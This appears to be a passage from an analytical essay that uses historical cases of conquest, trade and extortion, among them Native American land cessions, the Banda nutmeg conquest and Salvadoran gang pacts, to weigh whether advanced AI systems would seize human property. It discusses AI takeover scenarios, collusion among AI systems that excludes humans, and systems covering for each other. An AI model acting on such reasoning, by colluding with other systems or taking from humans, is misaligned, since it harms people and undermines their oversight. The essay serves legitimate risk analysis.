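*Raid or Trade?*, a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, describes frequent treaties and rare battles from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which warfare gradually took over. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, quoting the newspaper columnist John Tierney, puts the change a little later. It reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and that after the Civil War battles increased sharply while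 treaties stopped.

Treaties stopped partly because Congress ended treaty-making with Indigenous nations in 1871. Carlos, Feir and Redish write in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that the House of Representatives resented paying for treaties the Senate had approved without it. The government kept acquiring land through statutes and presidential orders, and a count of treaties leaves out those acquisitions.

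Tierney traces the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, but the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay that relies on Anderson and McChesney, dates it to 1865. If the later date is right, the army can't explain a change that began in the 1830s or 1840s. Demand for land grew over the same period. The settler population rose from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and in 1862 Congress promised a railroad company land along a route that crossed territory Native nations still owned. The army probably made war cheaper for settlers, but the counts don't show how much of the change came from the army and how much from demand for land.

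There is better evidence that officials compared the costs. Carlos and colleagues write that by 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. The government had little money and no standing army, and it feared an invasion from Canada. Native nations arguably had the stronger forces, partly because a bow was more accurate than a gun and quicker to reload. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war to satisfy a few intruders on Native land would cost other taxpayers a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth. He preferred to send troops against them.

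Taxpayers would have paid for a war in 1792 too, so shifting the cost to others isn't enough to cause a war. Jefferson's government would have had to raise the money, and it had little stake in what the intruders gained. Squatters later gained political power, and from 1830 Congress passed general laws that let them buy the land they had occupied at the minimum price.

### What buying meant

Native nations ceded much of the land while treaties still outnumbered battles. Carlos and colleagues tracked 1,855 present-day counties where Native nations had ceded land by 1871. In about 65 percent of them, the first cession came before 1840. So it matters a good deal whether those early sales were voluntary.

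Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, argue that raiding and trading were never separate choices. In their model, the settlers first choose a level of violence, and the Native nation chooses how much to resist. The settlers then offer a price for the land, and the nation either accepts or goes to war. Violence includes threats, as well as settlement that drives away game and spreads disease. The settlers use violence to get the land for less, and they use more of it when it costs them little or when resistance costs the nation a lot.

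Suppose such pressure cuts the owners' chance of winning in the earlier example from 30 to 15 percent. The least they will accept then falls from 20 to 5, and the most the settlers will pay falls from 40 to 25. The two sides would still sign a treaty, so a count of treaties and battles would not show that the owners' position had weakened.

The evidence on prices and terms mostly supports this. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested a theory of forced bargaining on the treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid. Carlos and colleagues found that a nation was more likely to cede land once even a few settlers had moved into a neighboring county. They also cite Arthur Spirling's study of 595 agreements, whose language became steadily harsher over the nineteenth century. The owners got worse terms even though demand for their land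 was rising.

Sellers also couldn't turn to another buyer. After Britain defeated France in North America, a royal proclamation of 1763 made the Crown the only lawful buyer of Native land, and the United States copied the rule in 1790. Sellers couldn't make the government pay, either. In 1851, according to the Independent Institute, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, and the government then failed to pay. The government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre, though it also had to survey the land and often waited years to sell it. In the same year, Native nations in California signed 18 treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation.

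Whether Americans bought land or took it depended mostly on the cost of force and who paid it. The local people's usefulness did little to restrain settlers, who wanted the land and could farm it themselves. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo give another reason why there was more war in the West. Settlers attack a nation with close ties to its land and little use for their goods because it is expensive to buy out.

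The part of this history that seems most relevant to AI is that the United States had built up its army for a different war, against the Confederacy. After demobilizing, it still had 25,000 soldiers, a third of them in the military division that covered the Great Plains. They were already on the payroll, so using them against Native nations cost little extra. In the contest models described earlier, rival AI systems also spend heavily on weapons to use against each other. A system that had already paid for its weapons would count only the cost of using them on humans, so rivalry between systems could make taking from humans cheaper.

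Other parts carry over less well. Army officers wanted promotion, but AI systems might not. AI systems might also judge relative strength better than settlers could, which would prevent some wars. But humans might struggle to tell how strong an AI system is, and so could turn down the best offer they would get. If both sides judged correctly, there would be no war, but the humans might get almost nothing for what they owned.

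### Nutmeg on the Banda Islands

The American settlers had little competition from other buyers, but English, Dutch and regional traders all competed for the nutmeg of the Bandanese. Until the mid-eighteenth century, nutmeg grew only on the Banda Islands, according to Het Scheepvaartmuseum, the Dutch maritime museum. Price theory predicts that a seller in this position will do very well.

The Dutch East India Company wanted to be the only buyer in the Banda Islands. Yuwono and ter Braake's *Conquest of the Banda Islands by the Vereenigde Oostindische Compagnie (1609–1621)* dates its systematic attempt to control the trade from its arrival in 1609. According to Histori Bersama, a site that publishes translated articles on colonial history, the islands' leaders drew the Dutch commander, Verhoeven, into a trap that year and killed him along with a trader and 26 other Dutchmen. His secretary,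 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, witnessed the killings. The site also reports that the Dutch finished building a fort but couldn't win a monopoly by trade, because they charged more than the English and the local traders.

The company made Coen governor-general in 1617. He had concluded that the company could control the nutmeg only by expelling or killing the islanders. In 1621 its directors approved an expedition. The company justified it by saying that the islanders had violated a contract, but the museum notes that the company had forced that contract on them.

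Coen conquered Great Banda, where most of the nutmeg grew. According to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage, more islanders died of hunger and hardship after fleeing to the mountains than from any other cause. The Dutch deported about 800 people to Batavia, now Jakarta, and tortured and executed 44 chiefs suspected of plotting to kill Coen. The company then divided the nutmeg gardens into plots and gave them to Dutch settlers.

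Nobody knows how many people died. Histori Bersama puts the population of the islands before the conquest at 14,000, and others put it at about 15,000. A common estimate is that only 1,000 were left afterwards. If these figures are right, the islands lost more than nine tenths of their people, but not all of them died. An unknown number escaped by boat and settled elsewhere in the region, and some others were deported or enslaved.

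Rival buyers endangered the Bandanese instead of protecting them, because a company could earn more by conquering the islands than by competing for the crop. Suppose a year's nutmeg sells for 100 in Europe if one company has all of it, and for 60 if two companies compete. Each competing company buys half the crop from the islanders for 20 and sells it for 30, so it earns 10. If one company conquers the islands, spends 30 a year on soldiers and workers, and sells the whole crop for 100, it earns 70.

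In principle, the company could also have had a peaceful monopoly. If it had paid the islanders 60 a year to sell to nobody else, it would have earned 40 instead of 10, and they would have received 60 instead of 40. But any islander could have made extra money by selling some nutmeg to the English, and no court would have stopped them. The company could hold the islanders to an exclusive contract only by force, and once it had that force on the islands, it had little reason to keep paying.

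So the chance that a rival would move first decided this case. The English didn't need to rob anyone to take away the company's future trade. They only had to offer better terms. The company might have held back because the islanders were useful, but other people could tend the trees. The Bandanese also couldn't leave the goods in the forest until someone had paid, as Leeson's African villagers did, because the trees were already there for anyone to take.

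Something similar could happen with AI systems if one place produced something they all needed. Advanced computer chips are a possible example, since only a few factories make them. A system might want to control those factories mainly to keep chips from its rivals, and then a rival's generous offer to the owners would make an attack more likely.

However, a chip factory needs its engineers much more than a nutmeg garden needed its original growers. Conquest would be a bad way to get chips until AI systems could run the factories themselves. The need for engineers protects humans less if a system only wants to stop its rivals from getting chips, because destroying a factory doesn't require engineers.

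### Furs in northern Canada

Europeans who wanted beaver fur needed the people who lived where the beaver did. The economic historians Carlos and Lewis describe how Native people hunted the animals, prepared the pelts and carried them to the traders. Until the 1720s, Native people also added value by wearing the pelts for a year or more, which made the long outer hairs fall out and the wool underneath easier for hatmakers to felt. Between 1713 and 1726, worn pelts sold in London for an average of 6.6 shillings, compared with 5.5 for fresh ones.

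The trappers could also refuse a bad offer, because at least 75 to 80 percent of Native labor still went into hunting for food, gathering and other work outside the trade. The traders relied on Native people for some of their own food. Carlos and Lewis describe the exchange as voluntary and write that trappers played the buyers off against each other when they could.

The main English buyer was the Hudson's Bay Company, which the Crown chartered in 1670. It kept posts on the coast and waited for people to bring furs, while French traders went inland to buy them. Carlos and Lewis built an index of how much trappers received in European goods for their furs. At Fort Albany, an English post, the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731. In 1732, when an important French trader called la Vérendrye entered the region, it rose to 81, so a trapper got about 16 percent more for the same furs. At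 York Factory, another English post, the index stayed at about 70 from 1724 until la Vérendrye opened a post nearby in 1738, and then it jumped too.

Carlos and Lewis attribute the increases both to competition and to higher fur prices in Europe. Judging by their figures, higher European prices alone don't seem to have been enough to raise what trappers were paid. The London price averaged about 5.3 shillings a pelt from 1713 to 1722 and about 7.4 from 1723 to 1731, a rise of 40 percent, yet trappers at Fort Albany got hardly any more until the French arrived. Both posts sold their furs in London, but York Factory raised what it paid trappers six years later than Fort Albany did. La Vérendrye may have picked places where the trade was already promising, but this is still fairly good evidence that a rival buyer helped the trappers.

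Competition also helped deplete beaver stocks. Native custom barred outsiders from trapping for trade on another group's territory but let them take beaver for food, so a hunter who spared an animal couldn't count on catching it later. When prices rose, trappers worked harder, and Carlos and Lewis estimate that stocks fell to about half the level needed for the largest sustainable harvest. Fort Albany received about 19,000 beaver pelts a year between 1700 and 1720 but 3,600 in 1770.

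### When the fur companies fought

Britain took over French Canada in 1763, and merchants in Montreal soon organized the North West Company to compete with the Hudson's Bay Company. According to *Fur Trade Rivalries (1795-1821)*, trappers got more for their furs and paid less for goods in these years. But some traders tried to bully trappers into dealing with one company, the companies sold more alcohol, and traders threatened and attacked each other.

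The worst violence was between the companies. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The North West Company*, Métis hunters working for the North West Company killed 21 settlers in 1816 from a colony that the Hudson's Bay Company had helped to found. Lord Selkirk, the colony's founder, then captured Fort William from the North West Company and arrested several of its partners. *Corporate Wars in the North* describes kidnappings, shootings, and an expedition by a Hudson's Bay man called Clarke into country with no large game, where Native people refused to trade with him. Sixteen of his men died before he returned to his post.

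By the late 1810s both companies were close to ruin. BCcampus' *The New HBC and the New Nation to 1860* reports that disease, famine and armed conflict spread across the prairies from 1818 and that the trade nearly collapsed. The companies merged in 1821, and the new Hudson's Bay Company was the only buyer in most of the region until the late 1840s.

The effect on prices is harder to determine because Carlos and Lewis's index ends in 1770. *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly (1821-1850)* reports that the company was profitable again by the late 1820s and that, in some historians' view, trappers may have paid more than necessary for goods because they had few other options. It also reports less violence, intimidation and alcohol. These changes are in the direction that theory predicts, but they don't give a precise measure of the effect, since epidemics and the shortage of animals were changing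 the trade at the same time.

The companies seem to have bought furs rather than seized them because they needed the local trappers. Neither company could have collected many furs after driving the trappers out, and robbing them would have meant fewer furs the next year. This was still true after the merger, when competition no longer protected the trappers. Competition did affect how much they were paid.

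Humans might be in the trappers' position while AI systems still need human work that they can't easily force people to do. The fur trade also gives reason to expect this to end. In the 1720s hatmakers learned to treat fresh pelts with mercury salts, and from 1730 fresh pelts sold for more than worn ones in almost every year. The trappers lost the premium for wearing the pelts, but Europeans still needed them to catch the beaver, whereas AI systems might learn to do nearly all of the work themselves.

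What the stronger party wants can also change. After Canada became a self-governing country in 1867, its government wanted land for settlement and made treaties with many of the northern nations. Carlos and Lewis write that this permanently changed the fur trade. The trappers' skill had given a fur company a reason to leave them where they were, but a government that wanted their land had much less reason to do so.

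## Whether rules among the strong extend to the weak

For most of the nineteenth century, American citizens bought and sold farms under secure titles, on land that their government had taken from Native nations or bought from them under pressure. The rule against theft protected citizens from each other but didn't protect Native nations. AI systems might likewise respect each other's property and still take from humans.

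Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI systems could respect each other's property without respecting that of humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes two AI systems that divide up the world and promise to leave each other's things alone unless they agree on a trade. This works without either system treating any part of Earth as human property, and if humans can't resist much, neither gains anything by including them in the deal.

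Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI system that saw another take property from humans wouldn't conclude that the other was a thief and refuse to deal with it, just as a visitor who sees a farmer collect eggs from his hens doesn't fear that the farmer will rob him. They add that people gave dodos no property rights, protect animals only where human tastes favor it, as with pets, and until fairly recently didn't respect the property of people from other cultures.

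The property game from earlier shows how sure the systems would have to be. Seizing the humans' wealth gave each of ten systems 20, and cost each of them 190 if it frightened them all out of investing. If x is the chance of such a fright, each system gains on average

20 − 190x,

which is positive when x is below about 0.105. So they needn't be certain that the robbery will stop at humans. About 90 percent confidence is enough, and less would do if we counted what the seized wealth could earn.

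Much also depends on how much humans own. They now own nearly everything, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems would accept this for long. If human wealth in the game were 2,000 instead of 200, each system would get 200 from a seizure and would come out ahead even if investment ended permanently. The systems therefore have the most to gain from a seizure early on, when they are also least able to carry one out. The danger would be greatest if their strength grew much faster than their share of the wealth.

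### Deals that humans can't join

AI systems would fear being next only if they had some doubt about what the others would do, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they could remove most of that doubt. One system might inspect another's mind to check that it is honest. If that proved too hard, the systems could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third system that both trusted. Humans couldn't take part, because they wouldn't be able to tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

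Guive Assadi has doubts about this, as described in the earlier discussion of treaty bots. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Daniel Filan pointed out that developers can keep a record of an AI system's training data and settings, which nobody can do for a person, and that a system might run an accurate simulation of a possible partner. Assadi agreed that simulation would be useful, since someone starting a business would love to test a future partner in a thousand situations to see whether he commits fraud. But he thought one could simulate humans too, perhaps by training a model on data about them. Filan replied that simulating AI systems would still be much cheaper. Assadi answered that this is a reason to hire an AI system instead of a human, but not a reason to rob the human.

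That answer seems right about the effort checking takes, but it doesn't help if the checks are good enough to remove the fear of being next.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how human ownership would end. They compare it to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey them. The mice make decisions by running over a board with options written on it. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt or what form of government would follow, but the mice very probably wouldn't stay in charge.

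The residents of that city could drop the mice's rights without weakening their own, since nobody would confuse the two. But the residents never needed the mice's law. Assadi's AI systems would have earned their wealth under human law over many years, and would lose something if people stopped trusting it. The two sides disagree about whether these systems could cut humans out and keep the rest of the law.

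### Three rules the systems could switch to

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi considers three rules that could replace the present one: property for a single dominant AI, property only for entities that are superhumanly good at coordinating, and property only for AIs as such.

A single AI system with no rivals needs no property rules, so Assadi's estimate of a 5 to 10 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, the fast takeoff described earlier, matters a great deal. The estimate of r (the payoff to software research) that he trusts most is also the lowest, and it comes from a long record of improvements to the chess program Stockfish. For soybean yields r is below 1, while researchers have put it between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. He expects r to be lower when AI systems have to generate their own data, because a system can discover new facts about chess on its own,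 but not about geography.

His estimate is a personal judgment, and it covers only one route to a dominant system. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several AI systems could also build one successor that represents all their goals, or find a way to fuse their minds. Assadi told Filan that he saw no point in merging, but said that a well-coordinated society of AIs that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy would worry him almost as much as a single system. He put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent even if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

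Assadi thinks humans would be safer with many AI systems if none dominates, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, they write that a thousand systems with a thousand odd aims are no better for humans than one. If developers could make one system in ten care about people, those systems might negotiate a tenth of the universe for humans, but Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near being able to make even that many care.

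Perhaps AI systems will be so much better than humans at making agreements that including humans won't be worth the trouble, just as humans don't make contracts with ants. Assadi borrows a reply from the researcher Katja Grace. People would gladly hire ants to clean the insides of pipes if they could explain the offer to them, and AI systems can explain an offer to a human.

He adds that large gaps in sophistication rarely lead to robbery within one economy. A man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, and might not after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. But a government much stronger than Amazon would punish the theft. The example shows that a sophisticated party will leave a simple one alone under an enforced law, while the dispute is over what happens without one.

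Filan asked why people eat pigs if fear of setting a precedent restrains the strong, since they could spare pigs to encourage future AI systems to spare humans. Assadi answered that pigs don't keep any rule against killing pigs, and that most people have never thought about being overtaken by AI, whereas AI systems will know that better ones are coming. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians, though they have thought a great deal about being overtaken. They have little reason, however, to think that an AI system will follow their example.

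Filan also thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every major way of coordinating. Language and trade were enormous steps, and a system that had taken the next one might regard humans roughly as humans regard ants. Assadi replied that there would then probably be further steps, so each system would have to worry about others taking them first. Assadi added that some systems would never take the step and would still be useful for other work. Filan agreed that it seemed unlikely there was exactly one step left.

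**AIs only.** The simplest rule would protect AI systems and nobody else. Besides expecting mixed alliances, Assadi doubts it because wars of extermination have been rare. In his view they came either from irrational ideology or from weapons and threats that a group had built up as a deterrent and then felt it had to use. (He thinks a law that treated every AI system as property would make a split between AIs and humans more likely, and points to Haiti, whose first emperor, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French there in 1804 after a successful slave revolt.)

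Filan suggested a different dividing line, between those who still do useful work and those who don't, which would put the weakest working AI on the safe side. Assadi answered that the weakest AI will also become obsolete one day and will want to keep its savings.

Even systems that never expect to become obsolete might hold back from robbing humans for fear that weaker systems would strike. Suppose the strongest systems do 60 percent of the work in an economy and pay weaker ones 40 units per period for the rest. Seizing everything humans own would bring in 5 units per period. If the weaker systems then demanded 15 percent more pay to cover the risk of being robbed, the strongest would pay an extra 6 units per period to gain 5.

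Filan suggested that the strong systems could get around this by also killing the weaker ones and running copies of themselves on the captured computers. Unlike conquerors of Alaska, AI systems could replace those they killed with copies of themselves, which would save up to 40 units per period in wages. Assadi replied that weaker systems could wreck their own computers before anyone captured them. He added that small, cheap models might always be the best choice for simple jobs, so the strong systems would have to rebuild them. Both called it an open question how hard it would be to wreck computers that had become very valuable.

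### Princes in British India

Assadi argues from history that the strong seldom take everything. One of his examples is India under British rule, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The historical record supports this, but it also shows that the British wanted something in return.

The British ruled much of India from 1757 to 1947 but never governed all of it directly. According to Iyer (2002), in *The Long-term Impact of Colonial Rule*, states under Indian rulers still covered about 45 percent of the area in 1911. The governments that followed the British took over the remaining states. Wikipedia's *Native states* records that the ruler of Hyderabad, the largest state, chose independence in 1947 and that India invaded and annexed it a year later. Elsewhere the transfer was mostly peaceful, and World History Encyclopedia's *Indian Princely States* says that the new governments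 eventually pensioned the rulers off.

But the princes had little freedom outside their borders. The British controlled their defense and foreign policy, stationed troops in several states, and collected tribute that in 1896 ranged from nothing to 28 percent of a state's revenue. Iyer found that the British annexed mainly areas with high agricultural potential. The princes' states covered 45 percent of the area but held only 23 percent of the people, so they had a little over a third as many people per square mile as the territory under direct rule.

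Between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed seven major states, four of them by refusing to recognize adopted heirs when a ruler died without a natural one. Indian soldiers in the British army mutinied in 1857, and some dispossessed rulers, including Jhansi's, became leaders of the revolt. Others, such as the rulers of Gwalior and Patiala, sent troops to help the British or protected Europeans. In 1858 the Crown took over from the East India Company and promised to annex no more territory.

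Taking from a few owners proved dangerous and then stopped, which appears to fit Assadi's argument. But the rulers who led the revolt had already lost their states, and several who might have been next fought for the British. Historians also disagree about what caused the mutiny. Iyer attributes the new policy to the help the loyal princes had given. World History Encyclopedia similarly attributes the general reluctance to depose rulers to the British need for allies, and to the risk of unrest, since many of the rulers were popular.

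Being dangerous also helped. When raiders called the Pindaris began plundering British territory in the 1810s, the East India Company gave their main leaders land and sent troops after the rest. Assadi made a related point to Filan, that weak groups such as insurgents can do heavy damage to a stronger one even if they lose. Filan agreed that the more valuable the things AI systems own, the easier they might be to damage, unless security also improved.

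Other cases Assadi gave Filan also have more to do with usefulness than with precedent. Spain gave the Aztec royal family noble status because it was easier to run Mexico through people everyone already obeyed. The Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered northern China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxes would bring in more. This is Olson's encompassing interest again, and it wouldn't protect humans who produced nothing, the people Assadi's argument is supposed to cover.

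### The Cherokee and the Tasmanians

Assadi accepts that the United States took far more from Native nations than most conquerors do, but argues that this was a mistake even by selfish standards. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up intensive farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to trade the rest for tools and training in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokee took up such farming and set up a government similar to the American one, but white settlers invaded their land anyway. The United States lacked the police to keep the settlers out, and Andrew Jackson, whom Assadi calls racist, abandoned the treaties and sent the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma. Other nations then had good reason not to trust American offers, which made the later wars longer and more expensive.

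Assadi told Filan that he isn't an expert on this history. The counts of treaties and battles loosely fit his account. Battles began to outnumber treaties in the 1840s, soon after the removal, but a larger army and growing demand for land could also explain that change.

Even if he is right about the cost, the wars came from other Native nations. The Cherokee's loss of their land didn't make American farmers doubt their own deeds, and settlers kept moving west to buy land. The alarm that is meant to protect the weak spread among other weak parties and hardly reached the strong. The Cherokee also had some standing in the stronger side's legal system. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the removal went ahead.

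Filan drew a further lesson, that a property rule is hard to restore once someone has broken it. He imagined that each AI system had a 0.5 percent chance of robbing humans at all. With 100 systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰,

or about 39 percent, and after the first robbery the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He hoped that AI systems would police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers. The difficulty, as Filan noted, is that nobody was in a position to police Jackson.

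Assadi thinks the colonization of Tasmania in the nineteenth century is the one case in which taking everything was clearly rational. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population gradually lost many skills, possibly including fire-making, although scholars dispute this. By Assadi's account, the settlers found no government to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanians killed each other in scattered fights, and the British moved the few surviving Tasmanians to a small island, where most of them died. Some people today descend from Tasmanian women whom seal hunters had taken as wives. Assadi thinks humans can avoid a similar fate because the gap between them and AI systems will open slowly and the two will already share a property system.

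### Where owners were safe and other people were property

Slavery is harder for Assadi to explain. The law in the American South protected a planter's claim to the people he had enslaved as well as his land and crops. Free white Southerners didn't stop investing for fear of being enslaved next, because the law used race to mark who could be a slave. Russian owners under the Bolsheviks had no such legal distinction to reassure them. Southern slavery lasted more than two centuries and ended because of a war, not because property owners lost confidence.

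Slaveholders had reason to fear the people they enslaved. After Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia in 1831, the state legislature debated abolition. Assadi told Filan that somebody compared slaveholding to running a tiger farm, which may be profitable for the farmer but endangers the neighbors. Virginia kept slavery despite a danger that everyone could see, because each owner collected all the profit from his slaves and bore only a small part of the risk.

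Slavery shows that a property rule can exclude a group for a very long time. But enslaved people were worth a great deal to their owners because they worked, so slavery doesn't give humans whose work has no value any reason to expect even the treatment enslaved people received.

Assadi uses the story of Martin Niemöller as an example of a line that moved. Niemöller, a German pastor, at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The people closest to the line were the next in danger. The weakest AI systems might therefore have good reason to defend human property, while the strongest might have much less reason to do so.

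### What separated the cases

Four cases that the two sides picked to make a point can't settle the matter, but they differ in useful ways:

| | Law in common beforehand | Contact | Allies on the stronger side | What the weaker side kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian princes | Treaties | Gradual | Strong, since the British needed them | Much of the land, under British control |
| Cherokee | Treaties and some use of American courts | Gradual | Too weak to stop the removal | New land far from home |
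| Tasmanians | None | Sudden | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Enslaved people in the American South | The same law, which treated them as property | Over generations | Few in the South | Not even themselves |

All four had a visible line between the groups, so a line alone doesn't determine the outcome. There will also be one between humans and AI systems, and the question is whether AI systems will treat it as the line that matters when they judge each other. Researchers could test this by letting an AI agent watch a second agent cheat either a human or another AI, then offering the first agent a deal with the cheater. If it asked for stronger guarantees in both cases, that would be evidence for Assadi. If it asked for them only when the victim was an AI, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right about the hens. It would also matter if agents distrusted every model but their own, because there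 would then be a line between AI systems too.

A shared legal system seems to help the weak only if someone enforces it against the strong side's own members, which nobody did for the Cherokee. If AI systems gain the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, we could look at where they keep their wealth to judge how secure human property is. AI systems would lose a lot by excluding humans if their savings depended on the same banks, land registers and courts as human property. If they kept separate records and settled their own disputes, they could stop honoring human titles and lose little.

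Gradual contact gave the princes and the Cherokee time to learn the other side's rules, but the Tasmanians never had that time. Assadi's argument depends on a slow takeoff, so estimates of r with the supply of chips held fixed are directly relevant, as is the size of the best AI system's lead over the next few. A small and shrinking lead would support his argument.

The princes did best of the four, and they were the ones whose help the stronger side needed against someone else. Humans would be in a similar position if AI systems lined up with the people or firms they work for instead of with each other. It would be a good sign if systems from different developers reported each other for stealing from humans rather than covering for each other. If AI systems could check each other's honesty far better than people could, pacts among them would be easier to form than pacts that include humans.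 Better tools for reading the inside of a neural network would narrow that gap in checking ability only if people could use them without trusting an AI system's account of the results.

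## What victims pay when coercers compete, collude or overlap

Henry Thompson expects people to lose less when the parties that rob them compete, while Mancur Olson expected them to lose less when a single robber has a secure position. Checking who is right is hard because victims seldom report extortion and extorters don't publish accounts. Researchers have nevertheless found usable figures for El Salvador, the Indonesian province of Aceh and the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo.

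### Two gangs and one delivery firm

In 2015 El Salvador had 103 murders for every 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world. Most of the violence came from two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, which fought each other for territory where they could extort businesses. On March 26, 2016, their leaders unexpectedly announced a pact. Each gang would stay out of the other's territory, and a committee of 12 would settle boundary disputes. The national homicide rate fell by nearly half within three months and stayed near that level until 2019.

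Brown, Montero and colleagues, in *Market Structure and Extortion*, measured how the pact affected extortion using the records of a large wholesale distributor that supplies shops and pharmacies nationwide. Before delivering in gang territory, a driver meets a gang representative and phones the firm's security team, which confirms and records the amount so that drivers can't invent payments and keep the money. The records cover 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019, ranging from 50 cents to $140 and averaging about $8. A truck that paid at all paid about $16 a day, roughly half the cost of the driver's labor.

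Before the pact, the distributor paid more in towns where both gangs operated than in towns with only one, but the contested towns were also richer, because gangs fight over the most valuable places. To separate the effect of competition from that of wealth, the researchers compared how payments changed in the two kinds of town after March 2016. If payments had risen by 5 percent in single-gang towns and by 28 percent in contested ones, for instance, the estimated effect of the pact would have been about 23 percent.

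To decide which municipalities were contested, they squared each gang's share of the gang homicides there over the previous three years and added the two squares. The sum is 1 if one gang committed all the homicides and 0.5 if each committed half. They treated the quarter of municipalities with the highest sums as single-gang and the rest as contested. After the pact, homicides fell sharply in the contested group and hardly changed in the other, so the classification seems to have picked out the right places.

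Payments in contested municipalities rose by 20 to 25 percent relative to those with a single gang. The increase became clear after about four months. It was about 35 percent in more developed municipalities, with no significant effect in less developed ones. Gangs asked for more each time rather than collecting more often.

These results held when the researchers classified towns by the gang membership of prisoners who had lived there, and when they accounted for a police campaign that the government was rolling out in some of the same towns. Payments in the two groups had followed similar trends before the pact. The evidence comes from one firm, but the causal claim looks fairly strong.

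### Why peace cost the shops more

Rivalry kept payments down in El Salvador, as Thompson would expect, but not in the way he describes, because neither gang could win customers by charging less. A shop in MS-13's territory couldn't pay Barrio 18 instead, and the distributor told the researchers that it had to pay whichever gang controlled the street where it was delivering. The distributor also had long-standing contracts with the shops, and it didn't cut its deliveries when payments went up.

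Brown and colleagues think that the war kept payments down because it used up the gangs' time and members. In their model, each gang chooses how hard to fight and how much to charge, and each activity makes the other more expensive. A simplified version shows how this works. If a gang charges e per delivery, it gets 10 − e deliveries to tax, because a higher charge raises prices and reduces sales. At peace it earns e(10 − e), which is largest when e is 5. During a war, each extra unit of charge might also cost the gang 2.5, because it has to bring members back from the fighting to enforce payment. It then earns

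e(10 − e) − 2.5e,

and its best charge is 3.75. A truce removes the extra cost, and the charge goes up by a third.

This result holds only if fighting and collecting interfere with each other. If the war cost a gang the same amount whatever it charged, the gang would charge 5 in both war and peace.

There is some direct evidence that the gangs shifted their effort. After the pact, police arrested more gang members for threats, but not more people outside the gangs. Weaker evidence suggests that gangs also spent longer on each payment and raised their demands most at shops that received valuable deliveries. Household income, household spending and brightness at night, a common stand-in for economic activity, didn't change significantly in the contested towns, so there is little sign that the gangs were taking more because peace had made those towns richer.

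AI systems might not face the same trade-off. A gang can't quickly double its membership, but an AI system that could run more copies of itself might collect at the full rate while fighting a rival. How much the fighting reduced collection would depend on whether both needed the same scarce resource, such as chips or electricity.

### Who paid in the end

The distributor passed the cost of extortion on to shops. Its margin, the difference between what it pays a manufacturer and what it charges a shop, rose by about 12 percent on deliveries nearest to an extortion payment. Each extra dollar of extortion added nearly a dollar to what those shops paid. The margin rose most on staple foods, which people can't easily give up, and didn't change significantly on toiletries. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on staples, so they probably bore a disproportionate share of the cost.

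Retail medicine prices rose by about 8 percent in the contested municipalities. The increase was the same for medicines from other distributors, so those distributors were probably paying more too. Hospital visits for chronic illnesses that get worse when people skip their medicine, such as diabetes, rose by about 9 percent. Visits for all illnesses combined didn't change significantly.

The 8 percent is surprisingly large. On an average line of goods, the distributor charged a shop $31 for goods that cost it $26, so a 12 percent rise in its margin adds only about 60 cents, or 2 percent of the price. Margins on medicines may be much higher than average, or gangs may also have begun to extort more from pharmacies directly. The Ministry of Health told the researchers that gangs extort pharmacies much less often than suppliers, but extortion of pharmacies could still have increased.

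### Checkpoints on the road out of Aceh

A Salvadoran delivery involved one gang, while a truck leaving Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, had to pay dozens of police officers and soldiers on a single trip. By Olson's reasoning, this is worse for the driver than paying one taker, because each taker ignores how its demand affects what the others can collect, a problem called double marginalization.

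Olken and Barron (2009) tested this in *The Simple Economics of Extortion* by sending surveyors, dressed as drivers' assistants, on 304 trips. The surveyors saw drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments, and as far as the researchers know, nobody at the checkpoints recognized the surveyors. Bribes, extortion and protection money came to about $40 on an average trip, which was 13 percent of the trip's total cost and more than the driver and his assistant earned from it. These estimates are from the 2007 draft (Olken and Barron, 2007), and the published ones may differ slightly. When the researchers interviewed other drivers after similar trips, the drivers reported more than twice as much as the surveyors had seen. Drivers may exaggerate so that their bosses give them more money for the road, which is a reason to be wary of surveys about extortion.

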